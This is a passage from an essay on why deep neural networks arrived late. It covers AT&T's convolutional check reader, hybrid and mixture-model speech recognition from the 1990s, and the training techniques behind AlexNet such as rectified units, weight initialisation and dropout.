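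The company's first date is interpolated between the prices of 1993 and 2000, and its second is based on the ten Pentium III clusters. The national laboratory would have had to devote ASCI Red to training for three weeks in 1997, or the Earth Simulator for nine weeks in 2002. Using the Earth Simulator would have delayed climate research. The laboratory could also have bought the same PC clusters as the company in 2000.

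These dates could easily be wrong by a few years. If the search had taken 1,000 runs instead of 100 and prices halved every two years, the dates in the last column would be six or seven years later, about 2007 for the company, except that the university group's would move less because fourteen cards cost far less than its budget. If the team had done most of its searching on small images, the dates would be earlier.

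A training set close to ImageNet's looks possible only from about 2005. By then a company could have afforded a hundred training runs for well under $1 million, so companies and national laboratories probably had access to enough computing power before they could have collected enough photographs. For an ordinary university group, hardware may have been the last obstacle until about 2007, still five years before AlexNet.

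In 2005, Microsoft was about as well placed as anyone to train a network like AlexNet. Simard, who worked there, knew how to train convolutional networks and was already trying graphics chips, and the company could easily have afforded a cluster. But his group worked on handwriting and printed documents, where convolutional networks already did well and Microsoft could sell the resulting software. No one there needed a program that could recognize animals in photographs, and no result published by 2005 would have persuaded a manager that a million labelled photographs and a year of failed training runs would produce one.

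## Check readers: neural networks in use at AT&T and NCR

Ten years before Microsoft, AT&T had good convolutional networks and a reason to use them on documents, and it turned them into a product. From the mid-1990s, banks used machines containing a convolutional network to read the amounts on checks. The check reader is a useful test of the view that fashion caused the neglect of neural networks, because it worked while machine learning researchers were turning to SVMs. Either the researchers ignored good evidence, or the check reader was weaker evidence than it seems.

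LeCun told Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history, that after the 1989 digit results, development groups at AT&T's Bell Labs approached the researchers about using neural networks to read faxed forms, zip codes and checks. AT&T then bought NCR, which built machines that sorted and photographed checks for banks. Clerks looked at the pictures and typed in the amounts, which was slow and expensive.

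### From a photograph to an amount

LeCun and colleagues described the reader in the later part of their 1998 paper. A check gives the amount twice, in numerals and in words, and the reader looked only at the numerals. On personal checks, the numerals are easy to find but often poorly handwritten. On business checks, they are usually printed but harder to find, because every company has its own layout and a date or check number can look like the amount.

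The system therefore kept many possibilities until the end and gave each a penalty, which was close to zero for those that looked likely. It first marked every rectangle that might contain the amount. Then it cut the ink in each rectangle into pieces, partly by tracing lines down from the top that went around strokes where possible and cut through them only when stuck. A piece could be a whole character or part of one, so the system tried different ways of joining neighbouring pieces. The convolutional network then scored each candidate against 95 printable characters and a "rubbish" category.

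Suppose someone writes 34 with an open-topped 4, and the system cuts the ink into three pieces: the 3, the hook on the left of the 4, and the upright stroke on its right. The main readings, with invented penalties, are as follows.

| How the pieces are joined | Reading | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, hook + stroke | 34 | 0.2 + 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3, hook, stroke | 361 | 0.2 + 1.9 + 0.1 | 2.2 |
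| 3 + hook, stroke | 81 | 4.0 + 0.1 | 4.1 |

The network might also take the hook for an L, with a penalty of only 0.1. The reading 3L1 would then have the lowest total, 0.4. To avoid choosing it, the system compared all the readings with a grammar that listed the valid ways to write an amount, none of which contains an L. It then chose 34, the remaining reading with the lowest total.

The system also uses the penalties to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. It gives each total t a weight of e^−t, which comes to 0.607, 0.111 and 0.017 for the three readings. The first weight is 83% of the sum, so the estimated probability that 34 is correct is about 83%. A bank that wanted very few errors would send this check to a clerk.

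LeCun and colleagues called this design a graph transformer network. The possibilities at each stage form a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, and each stage transforms one graph into the next. Because the calculations use smooth functions of the penalties, backpropagation can pass corrections back through the stages. If 34 is the right amount, the error is −ln 0.83, or about 0.19, and training reduces it by lowering the correct reading's penalty relative to those of the other readings. In principle, nearly the whole system could learn from checks labelled only with their amounts, without anyone marking where each character ends.

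*Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition* (Bottou and Le Cun, 2005) explains that the team copied the parts that found and cut up the amount from an older, hand-tuned reader. Training on whole checks adjusted only the network's last layer and some scaling factors in the grammar, because the team had just a few thousand check images. Clerks were typing in the amounts on far more checks than that every day, but the researchers evidently did not get those images. LeCun and colleagues called the benefit of this joint training minor for checks. It helped more in their system for handwriting on pen computers, where it reduced misread words from 4.6% to 3.2%.

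The team trained the network mostly on separate characters, first on 500,000 images of printed and handwritten characters, along with distorted copies, and then on characters cut from real checks. It also learned to reject badly cut fragments. The network was a version of LeNet-5 with about 60,000 weights. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio gave about 90,000 in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, apparently because one layer of their version had 336 units instead of 84. Training LeNet-5 on 60,000 digits took two to three days on one 200 MHz processor. In 1989 the same training would have taken several weeks and more data than the group had, so nobody considered it.

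### Half the checks

According to LeCun and colleagues, banks considered a check reader worth buying once it read half of all checks correctly with less than 1% errors, leaving clerks to handle the rest.

| Reader and test | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older reader, 646 printed business checks | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| New reader, the same checks | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| New reader, business and personal checks mixed | 50% | 49% | 1% |

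On business checks, the new reader cut the clerks' work almost in half, from about 200 of the 646 checks to 110. The error rate is less certain, since 1% of 646 is only six or seven checks. On the mixed checks, the reader barely met the banks' threshold, but that was enough for a product. LeCun and colleagues also reported that firms building systems for banks compared the reader with commercial rivals in 1995 and found it better.

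The improvement over the older reader doesn't show how much neural networks contributed, because the older reader seems to have contained one too. LeCun and colleagues attributed the improvement to a larger network with more training data, better use of the grammar, and a design that made the hand-written rules easier to adjust. They thought the easier adjustment was more important than it sounded.

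They dated the reader's first use in banks to June 1996. In a later Twitter thread, copied in flyingpenguin's *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell Labs*, LeCun recalled that banks began using a reader in 1995 and that the French bank Crédit Mutuel de Bretagne had used one in its cash machines a year earlier to verify amounts. The dates may refer to different versions.

### One check in ten

Histories of deep learning often mention that the AT&T system read 10% or more of all checks in the United States. The figure comes from LeCun himself. In their May 2005 slides, *Energy-Based Models for Sequence Labeling*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues wrote that the reader "processes an estimated 10%" of US checks, but they did not say who made the estimate. In the *Biographical Sketch* on his website, LeCun put the share at between 10 and 20% in the early 2000s, again without a source.

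Published counts don't settle what share of checks the networks read. The abstract of the 1998 paper gives several million a day, but its introduction gives millions a month. Bottou and Le Cun still wrote "millions of checks per month" in 2005, the year of the slides. Americans wrote roughly 50 billion checks a year in the 1990s, so a tenth would be about 20 million every working day. Five million a day would be 2.5% of the total, and five million a month would be about 0.1%.

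A machine could also process a check without reading it. If the machines handled 10% of US checks and rejected half of them, they read about 5%. The share may have grown as NCR sold more machines, and 10% is possible, but only NCR's own records could confirm it. Even 1% would have been 500 million checks a year, so neural networks were in large-scale commercial use whichever figure is right.

### The group splits up

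The team was reportedly at a restaurant celebrating the reader's deployment when AT&T announced that it would break itself up. In the 1996 split, the researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers who had turned their work into a usable system went to Lucent (a new telephone equipment company), and the people who sold the system went with NCR. AT&T's lawyers gave NCR the two patents on convolutional networks because NCR sold the machines. LeCun wrote in his thread that nobody at NCR knew what a convolutional network was, and he was more or less forbidden to work on his own invention.

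LeCun stopped working on machine learning, and said that neural nets "were becoming unpopular anyways". With Bottou he developed DjVu, a format for putting compressed scans of documents on the web. They also wrote up their work from the early 1990s, so the 1998 paper was partly a record of a project that had already ended, though later readers took it as a beginning. LeCun went back to convolutional networks in 2002, after leaving AT&T, and hoped that NCR would not notice. NCR apparently didn't, and the patents expired in 2007.

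Most of the remaining group left at about the same time. LeCun's *Image Processing Research Dept at AT&T Labs Research* includes a photograph, taken just before they left, that shows Vapnik, Bottou and Fu Jie Huang. By 2006 Vapnik and Bottou were at the electronics company NEC's laboratory in Princeton, and Huang was a doctoral student at New York University, where LeCun had become a professor.

LeCun's break is the kind of gap the fashion view depends on. One of the few people who knew how to train these networks stopped for about six years, and two years after he started again, he, Huang and Bottou published the NORB results. Without the break, they might have run a similar experiment in the late 1990s, though on slower computers. But the main cause of the break was a company's reorganisation. The unpopularity of neural networks made it easier for LeCun to leave the subject and meant that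 few others could carry on the work.

Some work also continued. Simard, who had belonged to the same group, published his simple recipe from Microsoft in 2003, while the patents were still in force. The break ended at about the time a university group could first have afforded to train AlexNet even once. The field may have lost several years of practice, but few people could have used that practice on large photographs during those years.

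### Why the check reader changed few minds

LeCun said in Intel's *The Oral History of AI* (2021) that people like him were sometimes seen as "marginal crazy people, who still clung to neural nets". Other researchers may not have known that banks were using his group's networks to read checks at the time.

Anyone who followed the subject could have known about the check reader. Bottou, LeCun and Bengio (1997) described it in *Global Training of Document Processing Systems Using Graph Transformer Networks* at CVPR, the vision conference from which LeCun withdrew a paper in 2012, and reported that it was already reading millions of checks. The 1998 paper explained it at length. Because these results were published, researchers can't cite secrecy as an excuse for overlooking them.

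The inventors of the SVM certainly knew that neural networks had succeeded. Vapnik worked in LeCun's department, and Burges, who wrote the SVM tutorial, was one of the collaborators whom Bottou and Le Cun thanked. They still thought SVMs worth pursuing, so ignorance or simple prejudice can't be the whole explanation for the neglect of neural networks.

Outside groups could read about the system, but copying it was much harder. They would have needed hundreds of thousands of labelled characters and many real checks, which banks are unlikely to hand out, and they would have had to write most of the software themselves. Many researchers and engineers at three companies had worked on the AT&T system. A professor with two students could not have repeated that work, and could not easily have told how much of the system's success came from the network rather than the grammar or years of careful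 adjustment. This supports the fashion view a little, since a larger field would probably have shared more.

Reading checks was also a narrow task. The characters are flat, there are only 95 of them, and a grammar rules out most mistakes. SVMs came close to convolutional networks on digits, so one might have worked in the same machine. A plain SVM would have been too slow, since it needed 14 million multiply-adds per character, compared with about 400,000 for LeNet-5, but Burges had found a way to reduce that to 650,000. The product therefore showed that a neural network was good enough to read checks, but not that it was necessary.

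A referee who dismissed the check reader as too narrow would have had a fair point about photographs. But much of the SVM's reputation also came from digits. Anyone who counted digit results in favour of SVMs, but called them too narrow when a neural network did equally well, was applying a double standard. This is the best support that the check reader gives to the fashion view, though we don't know how many researchers reasoned this way.

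LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that a large proportion of commercial programs for reading text already used neural networks trained by backpropagation. The engineers who built these programs had the most use for the evidence that neural networks worked, and they accepted it, while machine learning researchers, who wanted general methods, were losing interest. This is roughly what one would expect if people judged neural networks by how well they worked on their own problems.

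The AT&T group would have needed a success on a much harder problem to change the researchers' minds, and the hardware view is strongest on this point. Training LeNet-5 on digits took about 2.5 × 10¹² operations, and training AlexNet took 200,000 times as many. At the same speed, the processor that trained LeNet-5 in two to three days would have needed more than a thousand years to train AlexNet.

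The group's own neural network chips would not have solved the problem. One, ANNA, could do 4 billion multiply-adds per second in 1992, about nine times as many as the Pentium 4 did when training a network eleven years later. But it held only 4,096 weights and stored each to six bits, which was too coarse for training. It was useful for running a small network that another computer had trained.

A company may have been able to afford a single AlexNet training run by about 1998, but nobody had the photographs needed for it. At AT&T, the person most likely to ask for the money was working on DjVu.

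## Speech recognition: neural networks tried and set aside

Few researchers outside AT&T could test the check reader against their own methods, but speech researchers could compare neural networks with the standard method because groups tested both on shared recordings throughout the 1990s. Neural network research also had funding. Tebelskis (1995), a doctoral thesis on neural networks for speech, lists Siemens, the Japanese electronics company NEC, the US National Science Foundation and ARPA, the US military's research agency, among its backers. The networks mostly performed worse than the standard method, and speech groups made them their main method only after 2009. The field did not ignore neural networks, but it may have waited too long before trying them again.

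### Sounds, states and mixtures

Speech recognisers in the 1990s cut a recording into short frames, typically 100 per second, and described each frame with a few dozen numbers. They then searched for the words most likely to have produced those frames.

The standard recogniser had two parts. The hidden Markov model handled the order and timing of the sounds. It treated the word "fat" as a series of states for f, a and t, though most systems gave each sound three states, for its beginning, middle and end. At every frame the speaker either stayed in the current state or moved to the next, with fixed probabilities, so the same model fitted slow and fast speech. The states were hidden because the recogniser received only the frames and had to work out which state produced each one.

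The Gaussian mixture model described what each state sounds like. For a state q and a frame x, it calculates

p(x | q) = Σ cₘ N(x; μₘ, σₘ²).

Each N is a bell-shaped bump with its own centre μₘ and widths σₘ, and the weights cₘ add up to 1. One bump might cover f sounds spoken in a deep voice, and another might cover f sounds heard over a bad telephone line. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel uses similar bumps, but training does not move or reshape them as it does here.

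Sounds also change with their neighbours. The t in "tree" differs from the t in "tea", so the better systems modelled triphones, meaning a sound together with the sounds before and after it. With 45 sounds there are 91,125 possible triphones. Most are too rare to learn separately, so researchers let similar triphones share states, which they called tying. A mixture system that Microsoft used for comparison in 2011 had 9,304 tied states with 40 bumps each. Each bump had 39 centres, 39 widths and a weight, for a total of 29.4 million numbers.

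### Dividing by the prior

Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the mixture with a neural network. In this hybrid, the network looks at several neighbouring frames and estimates P(q | x), the probability of each sound given what it hears. The Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the frame given the sound. Bell (2023), in *Neural Networks for Acoustic Modelling 2*, a university lecture, derives the conversion from Bayes' rule:

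p(x | q) / p(x) = P(q | x) / P(q).

P(q), the prior, is the share of training frames that belong to sound q. The recogniser can ignore p(x) when comparing sounds because it is the same for all of them.

Suppose silence makes up 25% of the training frames and f only 2%. After some silence, the recogniser receives two frames of faint hiss, and for each frame the network gives silence a probability of 0.5 and f a probability of 0.3. Dividing these by the priors, 0.25 and 0.02, gives scores of 2 for silence and 15 for f. The hiss is therefore twice as common during silence as in the recordings overall, and 15 times as common during an f. Suppose also that silence continues with probability 0.9 and changes to f with probability 0.1, and that an f continues with probability 0.8. The recogniser multiplies the scores by these transition probabilities along each path.

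| Path | Without dividing | After dividing |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, silence | 0.2025 | 3.24 |
| Silence, f | 0.0135 | 2.7 |
| f, f | 0.0072 | 18 |

Without the division, the rarity of f lowers its score twice, once in the network's output and again in the Markov model, so the recogniser misses the f.

### The evaluations of the 1990s

ARPA paid for regular tests in which laboratories transcribed the same recordings. *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1994) describes a round in which people read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. Nine sites entered the main test, and all had to submit results using the same training recordings and language model (the part that estimates which words are likely to come next). The French laboratory LIMSI made the fewest errors, but its lead over a mixture system from Cambridge University was small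 enough that it could have been chance. There were only ten speakers, and three fast talkers caused an unusually large share of the errors.

Cambridge also had a hybrid called Abbot, built around Tony Robinson's recurrent network. A recurrent network feeds the outputs of some of its units back in with the next frame, so its output can depend on all the speech so far. *Large vocabulary continuous speech recognition using a hybrid connectionist-HMM system* (Hochberg, Renals and colleagues, 1994) reports that Abbot took part in the same round. At about this time, Renals, Hochberg and Robinson called their hybrids state of the art. Renals later wrote, in *(Deep) Neural Networks* (2013), that hybrids had done about as well as triphone mixtures on the newspaper sentences but made more errors on harder tasks.

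Broadcast news was harder because it included music, telephone interviews and people talking without a script. In the 1998 evaluation, according to Bell, a hybrid from several European and American groups had a word error rate of 20.8%, while the best mixture system had 13.5%. (The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.) *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes the hybrid and puts its error rate "some 30% higher" than those of the best systems. On Bell's figures, it was 54% higher than the best mixture system's.

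The hybrid did have some advantages. A simplified version could process speech in real time on a 450 MHz Pentium II, though with about a quarter more errors. The recurrent network was also small, with about 80,000 weights, while a large mixture system had far more parameters.

Robinson and colleagues published something close to what Gwern could not remember seeing from the 1990s, a graph of neural networks catching up with their rivals. They trained 16 networks, each with a single hidden layer of between 500 and 4,000 units, on between 9 and 74 hours of speech. The error rate kept falling as they added units and speech. They then trained a network with 8,000 hidden units on 142 hours. Combining it with the recurrent network reduced the error rate on a set of test recordings from 27.2% to 25.4%.

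That is a 7% reduction for roughly doubling both the network and the data. If every further doubling had helped as much, six more would have brought the hybrid's 20.8% down to about the level of the best mixture system. But doubling both quadruples the computation. The final network would have needed some 9,000 hours of speech. Training the 8,000-unit network took 21 days, so training the final one would have taken more than 230 years on the same hardware. Mixture systems would also have improved in the meantime. A funder who trusted the graph would have learned from it that larger networks of the same design were a poor investment, but not what design would be better.

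### Why mixtures stayed ahead

Mixtures were much easier to train on many computers at once. In each pass through the recordings, the training program calculates how well each bump fits each frame, then moves the bumps to improve the fit. A hundred machines can each process a hundredth of the recordings and add up their totals at the end of the pass. For the mixture with 29.4 million numbers, adding up the totals takes about 20 seconds over the standard office network of 2003.

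During training, a neural network changes its weights after every few hundred frames. The network that Microsoft trained on the same 309 hours in 2011 had 45.1 million weights. If PCs had shared the work in the simple way described earlier for AlexNet, adding up their corrections after every 256 frames, each pass through the data would have required about 434,000 exchanges, which alone would have taken 145 days. Speech groups that used neural networks therefore depended on special hardware. Robinson's group trained its recurrent networks on an array of 28 signal processors, whose memory limited the networks to 256 feedback units.

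Mixtures could also adapt to a new speaker. A person's voice tends to shift many sounds in similar ways, so a program can use a short sample of speech to estimate one formula for moving all the bumps, including those for sounds not in the sample. This method doesn't work on a neural network, which has no bumps. Robinson and colleagues attributed much of their deficit in 1998 to the lack of adaptation, though they admitted that it was partly their choice to work on other things.

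*BN Recognition Systems*, a side-by-side summary of broadcast news recognisers, shows that the competition was unequal even within Cambridge. The university's mixture system had separate models for men and women, considered two neighbouring sounds on each side, and adapted in five passes. Cambridge's recurrent-network system used the same model for everyone and considered one neighbouring sound on each side, within the same word. More people had spent more years refining mixtures, so the evaluations reflected differences in effort as well as in method.

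Neural networks also lost an early advantage. They are trained from the start to tell sounds apart, whereas each state's mixture was originally trained only to fit that state's own frames. Speech researchers later found ways to adjust a trained mixture so that the correct words scored higher than the alternatives. Cambridge's leading mixture system used this method, called discriminative training, in 2000.

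Speech researchers did not abandon neural networks completely. Cohen, Franco and colleagues had already added a network to one of the best existing recognisers and improved its accuracy, as they reported in *Integrating Neural Networks into Computer Speech Recognition Systems*. In the tandem method, a network first estimates the probability of each sound. The program takes the logarithms of these estimates and removes the correlations between them, because mixture models handle correlated numbers badly. The mixture model then uses the results as part of its input. This let a group use a network to combine many frames without giving up speaker adaptation or discriminative training.

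The tandem method was the obvious choice for an engineer with a good mixture system. But any benefit from a better network then had to come through a system designed around mixtures, and the group had less reason to find out what that network could do alone.

### Seven layers on Switchboard

Interest in hybrids returned in 2009, when networks with several hidden layers did well on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) brought together results from the larger tests that followed, by groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The most informative results are Microsoft's on the Switchboard telephone conversations. All the systems below except the last were trained on the same 309 hours of speech, and each network row adds a change to the one above.

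| System | Adjustable numbers (millions) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 29.4 | 23.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer, seeing one frame | 43.6 | 26.0% |
| And five more frames on each side | 45.1 | 22.4% |
| And seven smaller hidden layers instead of one | 45.1 | 17.1% |
| And more accurate labels for the training frames | 45.1 | 16.4% |
| And about two-thirds of the weights removed | 15.2 | 16.1% |
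| Mixture with 2,000 hours and speaker adaptation | 102.4 | 17.1% |

The network made almost a third fewer errors than a mixture trained on the same speech, and slightly fewer than one trained on more than six times as much. However, mixtures could do better with limited data than the first row shows. The system in that row went through each recording once and did not adapt to the speaker. Bell gives an error rate of 19.3% on the same test for Cambridge's 2000 system, which used six passes, adaptation and a combination of several models. The network's lead over that system was about three percentage points, instead of seven and a half. The network also used a single pass and no adaptation, so it could probably have improved further.

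The networks also reduced errors on other tasks, by varying amounts. With 24 hours of spoken searches on mobile phones, they reduced the share of sentences containing an error from 36.2% to 30.4%. With 50 hours of broadcast news, the word error rate fell only from 18.8% to 17.5%, and with 1,400 hours of YouTube videos, it fell from 52.3% to 47.6%.

### Which changes could have come earlier

More data can't have been essential for the networks' success. They beat mixtures after training on 24 hours of speech, and Robinson's group already had 142 hours in 1998. The Switchboard conversations had existed for two decades. More data certainly improved the networks, but if speech recognition had needed a large labelled collection, as vision arguably did, the 24-hour system should have failed.

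Showing the network several frames at once lowered the error rate on Switchboard by 3.6 points, but Bell notes that hybrids had used this technique since 1990. The important differences from the older hybrids were the numbers of hidden layers and outputs.

Going from one hidden layer to seven without adding weights accounts for 5.3 points, the largest step in the table. Layer-by-layer pretraining accounts for less than one of those points. Depth helps for the reason Bengio and LeCun gave in their argument about templates. A network can detect low-frequency and high-frequency patterns separately and combine them in later layers, while a mixture needs a separate component for every combination.

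The table doesn't show the effect of having more outputs, because every network in it already distinguished the 9,304 tied states. Older hybrids usually had one output per sound, or a few dozen in total. Microsoft found that tied states worked clearly better than plain sounds on the mobile phone searches. Hinton and colleagues concluded that most of the gain over mixtures came from tied states and neighbouring frames. That is hard to reconcile with how much depth helped, unless they meant to contrast these two changes with pretraining, which had received much of the credit.

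Those outputs were simple to get. One trains an ordinary mixture system, uses it to label every training frame with a tied state, and trains the network to predict the labels. Cambridge researchers had published a good method for tying states by 1994, so this procedure required no new discovery. Yet Bell says that in the 1990s people considered it hard to make a hybrid take neighbouring sounds into account. They split the problem between separate networks, one for the sound and others for its context. The 1998 hybrid did this for 676 classes, but its context networks had a single layer and relied on features that the recurrent network had learned for telling sounds apart regardless of context.

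Slow hardware explains part of this. Connecting 8,000 hidden units to 9,304 outputs takes 74 million weights, about 30 times as many as the entire 1998 network had. But a smaller set of states would have been feasible. Microsoft's system for mobile phone searches had only 761 outputs and five hidden layers of 2,048 units, or roughly 19 million weights. Training it with ten passes through its 24 hours of speech, without pretraining, takes about 10¹⁶ operations. Robinson and colleagues report some 10¹⁵ weight updates for their 8,000-unit network, which is about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. Their hardware did this in 21 days, so it could have trained something like Microsoft's network in about five weeks, if it had enough memory.

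The same calculation for Switchboard gives 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, a little over half of AlexNet's total, which would have taken nearly three years on 1998 hardware. Graphics chips made the Switchboard result practical. Hinton and colleagues say these chips made training 10 to 100 times as fast. So a good deep hybrid for a small task was possible about ten years before anyone built one, but the more impressive result on Switchboard required faster hardware or a far larger budget.

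At five weeks a run, a group in 1998 could have done only ten experiments a year, and it would not have known that seven layers were worth trying. But it could have looked for a good design on TIMIT, as Hinton's students later did. Hinton and colleagues found that the exact number of layers and units made little difference on TIMIT, so the search need not have been long. They also report that with tied states, a network with just two hidden layers and no pretraining can beat a well-trained mixture, and such a network would have been a modest step from those of the 1990s.

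Hinton and colleagues write that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the early 1990s were adequate for training deep networks on large amounts of speech. Hinton had little reason to make excuses for people who gave up on neural networks, so his view carries some weight, although several of his co-authors came from groups that had relied on mixture models. But the statement is about large tasks around 1992 and doesn't cover the years from about 1998 to 2009, when a medium-sized experiment was feasible but the people best placed to run it had good mixture systems to improve.

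I would call this a gap, but only mild neglect. Someone deciding what to fund in 1999 would have seen a hybrid that made 54% more errors than the best mixture system, and a graph suggesting that it would take centuries of computing to catch up through size alone. It was sensible to put most of the money into mixtures. It was harder to justify spending almost nothing on hybrids with a different design, because the mixture groups already had the tied states that the hybrids lacked, and trying them in a hybrid would have taken one research group perhaps a year.

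The work on mixtures later helped neural networks. The networks of 2011 took their tied states and training labels from mixture systems, and Microsoft found that labels from a more accurate mixture produced a more accurate network. If everyone had worked on networks from 1990, these tools might have taken longer to develop.

Speech groups switched quickly to neural networks once the networks won on the shared tests. Five years after the first results on TIMIT, *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Maas, Qi and colleagues, 2014) described deep networks as a central part of nearly all the best recognisers.

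## Whether more researchers would have found the training techniques sooner

Speech groups had tied states for about fifteen years before anyone used them well in a deep network. The techniques behind AlexNet may have gone unused in a similar way. If so, this is where extra researchers could have helped most. In *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, a set of slides from about 2015, Hinton wrote of backpropagation in 1986, "We all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed." He gave four reasons for the failure: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights "in a stupid way", and they used the wrong non-linearity, the curve that turns a unit's total input into its output.

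Hinton's figure for computers is about right, since AlexNet's two graphics cards were roughly four million times as fast as LeCun's 1989 workstation. The last two problems could be fixed at no cost once someone had the right ideas. Hinton doesn't list neglect by other researchers, although he often complained about it elsewhere. But he was listing the method's faults, and neglect could still explain why it took more than twenty years to correct them.

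Hinton had earlier given a different answer. The abstract of his talk *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings* names scarce labels and the difficulty of finding good weights as the problems, and pretraining as the solution to both. Machine Learning FAQ's *Why did it take so long for deep networks to be invented?* gives a similar account, crediting faster computers and pretraining. By the time of the slides, Hinton thought pretraining wasn't needed to find good weights and helped mainly when labels were few.

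### Rectified units

A rectified linear unit outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The older S-shaped units flatten out when their input is large, so corrections hardly pass back through them during training. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 when its input is positive, so it passes corrections back without shrinking them.

The rectifier is a very simple non-linear function, and it wasn't new. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) cites recurrent networks from 1996 and 1998 that used it. In LeCun's group, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) compared several non-linearities for object recognition and called those that combined rectification with a contrast adjustment "the single most important ingredient" for accuracy. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, then tried rectified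 units on the cluttered version of the NORB toy images.

| Hidden layers | Pretraining | Errors, S-shaped units | Errors, rectified units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 23.0% | 17.8% |
| One | Yes | 18.7% | 16.5% |
| Two | No | 23.6% | 17.6% |
| Two | Yes, both layers | 18.8% | 15.2% |

Changing the activation function, which takes about one line of code, helped more than pretraining did. It helped even in networks with a single hidden layer, so researchers could have discovered this without training a deep network.

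On digits, though, the benefit was easy to miss. In Glorot and colleagues' networks without pretraining, rectified units reduced the error rate from 1.57% to 1.43%, a difference of 14 digits out of 10,000, which could be chance. On the cluttered toy images, the same change reduced the error rate from 19.3% to 16.4%.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper, gives speed as the reason for using rectified linear units. In its measurements, networks with these units learned several times as fast as equivalent networks with S-shaped ones. If the speedup was fivefold, training AlexNet without them would have taken four weeks, and Krizhevsky could have completed at most 13 full runs in a year instead of 66. When the price of computing halves every two years, it takes more than four years for hardware to become five times as fast at the same price.

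One reason for the delay may be that backpropagation uses slopes, so a curve with a sharp corner looks unsuitable. A unit that is off also passes back no correction. To see whether this hurt training, Glorot and colleagues tested a smoothed version of the curve. Without pretraining, it did worse than the sharp one on all four of their image datasets.

### Starting weights that are 1.7 times too small

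Suppose a layer has n units whose outputs vary independently around zero, and the starting weights have variance V. An S-shaped curve is almost straight near zero, so each layer multiplies the signal's variance by roughly nV. If nV is 1, the signal keeps its size.

A common rule was to draw each weight evenly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n. This gives V = 1/(3n), so nV is 1/3. After five layers, the variance falls to 1/243 of its original value and the signal to about a sixteenth of its original size. Corrections shrink in the same way as they travel back. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) proposed limits of ±√6/√(n + m) instead, where n and m are the sizes of the layers on either side. This is a compromise between preserving the signal going forward and the corrections going back. Between two layers of 1,000 units,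 it raises the limit from 0.032 to 0.055.

The improvement therefore makes the starting weights 1.7 times as large. Anyone who had used 1/√n as the standard deviation of the weights, rather than as the limit of their range, would have made the same improvement by accident. Some of what outsiders took for black magic may have been details like this.

Glorot and Bengio tested the rule on networks with five hidden layers. Some of their images were artificial and showed one or two triangles, parallelograms or ellipses, which could overlap. With tanh units, which are S-shaped but centred on zero, larger starting weights reduced the error rate from 27.2% to 15.6% on these images, but only from 1.76% to 1.64% on digits. Networks with the S-shaped unit that Rumelhart and colleagues used in 1986 misclassified 82.6% of the artificial images, close to the roughly 89% expected from guessing among the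 nine possible answers.

The calculation can be done without a computer, and the problem it addresses was old. Sepp Hochreiter had described in 1991 how corrections vanish as they pass back through many layers. But over the next nineteen years, most people had little reason to look for the fault. They trained networks with one hidden layer because deeper ones had done no better, and a network with one hidden layer loses little from slightly small weights.

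The formula was not essential either. *On weight initialization in deep neural networks* argues that the formula is a poor choice for rectified units. Such a unit is off about half the time and passes on only half of the signal's mean square, so its incoming weights should start larger. For their ImageNet network, Krizhevsky and his co-authors tried different sizes until the network began to learn. This usually took a few attempts, so anyone who knew that the size mattered could find a workable one with little effort.

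### Dropout

Hinton, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and two others introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. Dropout switches off each hidden unit with probability ½ for each training example. After training, the network uses all its hidden units but halves their outgoing weights, because about twice as many are on. The result approximates an average over 2^H networks that share weights, one for each subset of the H hidden units.

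Researchers had long known that averaging the predictions of many models helps. Bagging, a 1996 method, does this with models trained on different random selections of the data, but it takes a lot of computation with large networks. In his slides, Hinton also credits Bengio's group with having already hidden random parts of the input when training networks to restore damaged images. Dropout extended this technique to hidden units.

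Unlike the changes to units and starting weights, dropout made a clear difference on digits. The best published result for an ordinary network, without pretraining or distorted copies, was 160 errors on the 10,000 test digits. Dropping hidden units and limiting the size of each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130, and dropping a fifth of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110. A difference of 50 errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

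Dropout mattered even more on photographs. On the 2010 competition set, a forerunner of AlexNet got its first guess wrong 48.6% of the time without dropout and 42.4% with it. The best earlier method, which did not use a deep network, was wrong 45.7% of the time, so the forerunner beat it only with dropout. Dropout increased the training time on one graphics card from two days to four.

However, the network without dropout also lacked two large layers, because they caused serious overfitting without dropout. The gain of 6.2 points therefore measures the combined effect of dropout and those layers.

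### Pretraining, which AlexNet did without

In Hinton's version of pretraining, each hidden unit turns on with a probability that depends on the image. The network then reconstructs the image from the hidden units, and the hidden units respond to the reconstruction. Each weight changes in proportion to how often its pixel and hidden unit are on together with real images, minus how often they are on together with reconstructions, so the weight rises if the figures are 30% and 20%. Hinton had announced an algorithm for learning deep networks of this kind in *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* (2005), a year before the paper that revived interest.

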